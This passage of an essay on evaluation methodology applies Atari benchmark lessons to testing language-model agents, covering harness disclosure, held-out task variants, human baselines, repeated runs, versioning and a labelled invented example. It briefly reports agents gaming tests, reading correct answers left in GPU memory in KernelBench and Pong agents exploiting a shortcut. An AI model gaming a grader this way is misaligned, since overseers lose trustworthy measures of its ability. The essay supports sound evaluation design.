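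Some researchers also keep the better of two results, as Atari researchers did when they reported the best score during training. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema that makes the model write each game's rules as a program. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a different model or more reasoning effort and kept the higher score. This can only raise the total, so comparing it with single-run scores is unfair, although the reruns are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 13.3% with the official harness to 95.4% with Schema.

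These repeated runs measure fewer sources of variation than Atari seeds do. A new Atari seed trains the agent again from scratch, while a new run of a language-model agent reuses the same trained model. This is closer to having one trained DQN agent play another set of games. The results therefore show how reliably a particular model performs, but not whether its training method would work as well if developers used it again.

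## How should a test of AI agents be specified and reported?

Researchers usually define a reinforcement learning algorithm mathematically, for an agent in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a distribution of starting states, rewards, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. They then test the algorithm in software, where wrappers and default settings determine what those parts are. Castro calls this mismatch the formalism-implementation gap. When a paper describes one problem and reports scores on another, readers often can't tell whether a result comes from the algorithm or the settings.

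People originally played Pong and Breakout, for example, with a paddle controller, which moves smoothly, but the ALE reduces its movement to three options. The agent therefore faces a different control problem from the one the games' designers had in mind.

The first two columns of this table follow Castro's account of the ALE. The third extends it to language-model agents.

| In the mathematics | In Atari | In a test of language-model agents |
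|---|---|---|
| States and observations | Frame skip, frame stack, greyscale | What the harness puts in the model's input and what it deletes |
| Actions | Full or minimal set | Tools, their versions and permissions |
| Starting states | Number of idle actions | Files, accounts and data present at the start |
| Rewards | Clipped or raw points | The grader and any partial credit |
| Next states and endings | Sticky actions, lives, time limit | Tool errors, retries, limits on steps, time and cost |
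| Discount factor | 0.99 in training, none in scores | Whether a slow or expensive success counts for less |

### Three sets of advice for Atari

Castro makes six recommendations:

1. State how each part of the mathematical problem corresponds to the software.
2. Give the discount factors for training and evaluation, and use the same evaluation factor for every algorithm.
3. Give the length of the experiment and explain why it suits the question.
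4. Name the tuning environments and the test environments, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the test environments.
5. Rely less on aggregate scores and more on individual games.
6. Prefer benchmarks that are well understood, diverse, easy to extend and free of experimenter bias.

A researcher could follow all six of Castro's recommendations with almost any settings, because they mainly ask for disclosure. Machado and colleagues instead chose particular settings, as did Toromanoff and colleagues in their protocol, SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning).

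| Choice | Machado and colleagues | SABER | Castro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions, lives, action set | 0.25, no life signal, all 18 actions | Same | State each as part of the problem |
| Frame skip | Five in their experiments | Not specified; four in the experiments | State it as part of the problem |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 100 hours, or 5 minutes without a reward | State it as part of the problem |
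| Training length | Results at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames | Same | Choose it to suit the question |
| Tuning games | Separate from test games | Not specified | Separate from test games |
| Score for each game | Average of the last 100 training games | Same | Confidence intervals and full distributions |
| Summary | Every game listed | Median, mean and five bands, from under 1% of the world record to above it | Individual games first |
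| Training runs | 5 for DQN, 24 for Sarsa | 1 for most games, 5 for 14 games | Enough to show uncertainty |

SABER is detailed but has gaps. Toromanoff and colleagues tuned one setting of Rainbow-IQN on five games and then included those games in its overall score, which Castro's fourth recommendation would rule out. SABER also doesn't specify how many frames to hold each action, so two laboratories could follow it exactly and use different numbers.

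The frame skip can be treated as part of the agent or part of the test. Machado and colleagues call the agent's time scale "an algorithmic choice", while Castro treats it as part of the problem. A test of which complete agent plays best should let each agent's designers choose the skip, but a test of which learning algorithm is better should use the same skip for both. Designers of language-model tests must likewise decide whether the harness is part of the agent or part of the test.

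### A procedure for language-model agents

Two official guides cover parts of this topic. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on testing models and agents and described it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. That guide formally excludes agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. Together with the lessons from Atari, these guides suggest seven steps.

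1. State the claim. "Model A repairs software better than model B in the same harness" and "customers will get more bugs fixed with product A" require different tests. The International Network advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they choose tasks. PREP-Eval, a protocol for AI evaluations, adds pre-registration, so that readers can see whether the researchers revised their goals after analysing the results.

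2. Write down the problem, using the third column of the first table. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a "Harness Card" for this, which also covers how the harness checks the model's work and when a human must approve an action. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixing tool versions, freezing the environment and clearing all data between tasks. KernelBench left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where agents could read them. An automatic solver for each task can show that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a correct solution.

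3. Separate what the benchmark fixes from what developers may choose. The International Network recommends always grading outputs in the same way, but standardising how models produce them only as far as the purpose requires. To compare models, researchers can use one harness for all of them or vary the harness systematically. To compare products, they should let each developer supply a harness and publish its details. Equal step limits do not make costs equal. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the harness changed a model's pass rate by at most eight percentage points but changed the amount of text processed per solved task by up to 40 times.

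4. Hold out some tasks, and make simplified variants of them. Secret tasks prevent agents from copying published answers. NIST started a programme in 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secrecy would not have exposed the Pong agents that watched their opponent. For that, the benchmark needs variants that people find no harder, such as a software repair task with renamed files or an irrelevant tool removed. The designers should check this with people and report the original and variant scores side by side.

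5. Describe the human baseline. Readers need to know how many people took part, what they already knew, how long they practised, which tools they had, how much time they were allowed, and how the score treats those who gave up. If there is no baseline, the report should say so. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that try to improve scientific models, names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

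6. Report several runs, with intervals, and say whether each interval allows for new runs, new tasks or both. Princeton University researchers urged NIST to make reliability a main objective alongside accuracy. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research tasks, changing the harness moved the best of three scores by at most 0.035 for any model. It moved Kimi's average of three by up to 0.055, because some harnesses made its results more consistent.

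7. Give every change a version number, including changes to the grader, limits or harness. The log should record what changed, why, and how it affected scores. Running a few old agents on both versions lets readers connect new results with earlier ones. A version name should also refer to only one set of settings, unlike "v5" in the Atari libraries.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a laboratory tests two agents, A and B, built on different models, on 200 office tasks. The "notes" harness carries forward only what the model writes down, and the "history" harness keeps the whole conversation. The laboratory runs each harness with a limit of 50 steps and with a limit of 200, which makes four settings. Each agent attempts every task five times in each setting.

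| Harness | Step limit | A | B | A minus B, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 50 | 46% | 40% | +6 (3.5 to 8.5) |
| Notes | 200 | 50% | 52% | −2 (−4.5 to 0.5) |
| History | 50 | 48% | 53% | −5 (−7.5 to −2.5) |
| History | 200 | 54% | 65% | −11 (−13.5 to −8.5) |
| Average | | 49.5% | 52.5% | −3 (−4.2 to −1.8) |

The intervals are based on an assumed standard deviation of 2 points for the score of a single run. The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, and the interval extends about 2.5 points either way. It accounts for the variation expected from repeating the runs, but not from choosing different tasks.

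If the laboratory published only the first row, A would rank first. More runs would make that result more certain but would not show that B wins elsewhere. B leads by 3 points on average across the grid. The history harness raises A's average by 3 points and B's by 13, while the longer limit raises them by 5 and 12, so B gains much more from extra memory and time.

The overall average also depends on the choice to weight all settings equally. Suppose a company does 70% of its work in the first setting and 10% in each of the others. A's weighted lead is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2 − 5 − 11) = 2.4 points, and A is the better purchase.

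The laboratory should publish the whole table and the cost per completed task. If it needs a one-sentence summary, it could write, "B's completion rate was 3 percentage points higher with the four settings weighted equally, but A's was 6 points higher with the notes harness and a 50-step limit." A headline calling B the better agent would mislead the company in the example.

### One standard or varied conditions?

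Machado and colleagues wanted a single standard partly because training agents on Atari games takes a lot of computation, so researchers often reuse published scores instead of retraining old agents. A standard also prevents developers from picking whichever setting makes their agent look best.

But developers can tune their agents to a standard, and the standard itself may suit some agents better than others. Zhang and colleagues accept a common harness as a valid way to compare models, but warn that the ranking applies only to that harness. They tested three similarly capable models with three harnesses on 100 software tasks:

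| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% |

A different model ranked first with each harness. Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of models across every pair of harnesses and found that the order reversed in six of nine cases, the most possible with three harnesses. However, two of those reversals depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 with the improved harness, a difference of one attempt in 200 over two runs of 100 tasks.

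They also report that scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. That ratio reflects the experiment's design, because they chose models with similar scores and deliberately different harnesses. They don't claim that the ratio applies elsewhere.

Other evidence is mixed. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse rankings, and in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) the best harness for four of the model families differed between benchmarks. But the three models in *Beyond Final Scores* kept the same order in all three harness settings. Reversals are more likely when models have similar scores, which is also when people most want a ranking, so a second harness is most useful when the first shows a small lead.

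Varying the conditions doesn't have to take more attempts. The invented grid took 8,000, compared with 2,000 for five runs of both agents in one setting, but the laboratory could instead spread a smaller number of runs across the grid. With four runs per agent, the average lead would have a standard error of about 1.4 points whether all four runs were in one setting or there was one run in each of the four settings. Spreading the runs would cover more conditions, but the result for any single setting would be uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. The laboratory would also have to build and maintain a second harness.

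A sensible compromise is to keep one fixed setting for comparisons over time and add a small set of other conditions that changes with each version of the test. If the designers keep some of those conditions secret until the evaluation, developers can't tune their agents to them.

### Scores or explanations?

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that better specifications would not solve the main problem, because reliable rankings usually take too much computation and a ranking doesn't explain why an algorithm works. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 simple tasks, then drew smaller samples from these runs to imitate ordinary studies. They advise against trusting bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more seeds when they weighted the tasks so that no algorithm could win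 through favourable weighting alone.

These numbers don't apply directly to Atari, because Jordan and colleagues averaged all the scores, and the interquartile mean needs fewer runs than that average does. Even so, 100 seeds would take more compute than is available for most full-length Atari studies.

They propose more "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm behaves. Of the 144 reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from a 2022 conference, 91% contained benchmark comparisons and 35% contained such experiments.

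In one of their own examples, Jordan and colleagues compared exploration methods in a small world of four rooms, with a reward of 5 ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. Some agents got a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and others began episodes in places they had rarely visited, an idea related to Go-Explore. The researchers measured how close each agent's values came to the best possible ones in every location. The agents that started in rarely visited places learned to act well in more of the rooms, which a score from the usual starting point would not have shown. None of the methods came close to the best values everywhere, which gave the researchers a new question to investigate.

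Findings from the Four Rooms environment may not hold for a large network playing Atari. Jordan and colleagues therefore keep benchmarks in a smaller role, to check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment.

Defenders of benchmarks reply that shared scores help a field advance. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), a public collection of experimental results, argues that open data and consistent metrics and benchmarks would speed up reinforcement learning research. Machado and colleagues credit the ALE with encouraging more generally competent agents. It is hard to know how much progress shared scores caused, because no comparable field worked without them. But they did help researchers find mistakes. Because SimPLe and its baseline had played the same 26 games for the same number of steps, Kielak could show that SimPLe's lead depended on the baseline being undertrained.

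A score can't show what a benchmark is evidence of. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) recommends that researchers work out what each benchmark represents before deciding what it is relevant to.

Castro agrees with Jordan and colleagues that explanation is needed, but thinks an old benchmark is a good tool for finding it. He accepts that the ALE may have outlived its usefulness if the only goal is to play Atari well. It still has advantages as a scientific instrument because reviewers understand the games, independent designers made them, and researchers can alter them. One extension gives agents a continuous joystick on the same emulator, so researchers can compare continuous and discrete control without changing the game.

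The altered Pong games support Castro's argument. Most of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested already won ordinary Pong easily, so it was easy to see that their scores fell sharply in the altered game. The score of an agent that had never learned Pong could not have fallen much. But an explanation found on Atari may apply only to Atari, as the advantage of reward clipping partly did, so researchers still need to test it elsewhere.

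ARC-AGI-3 could now serve the same purpose, since the best models score close to 100% with the Provider Adapter. Researchers could switch off the adapter's two memory features one at a time and measure how much the score drops. OpenAI changed both features together and did not test them separately.
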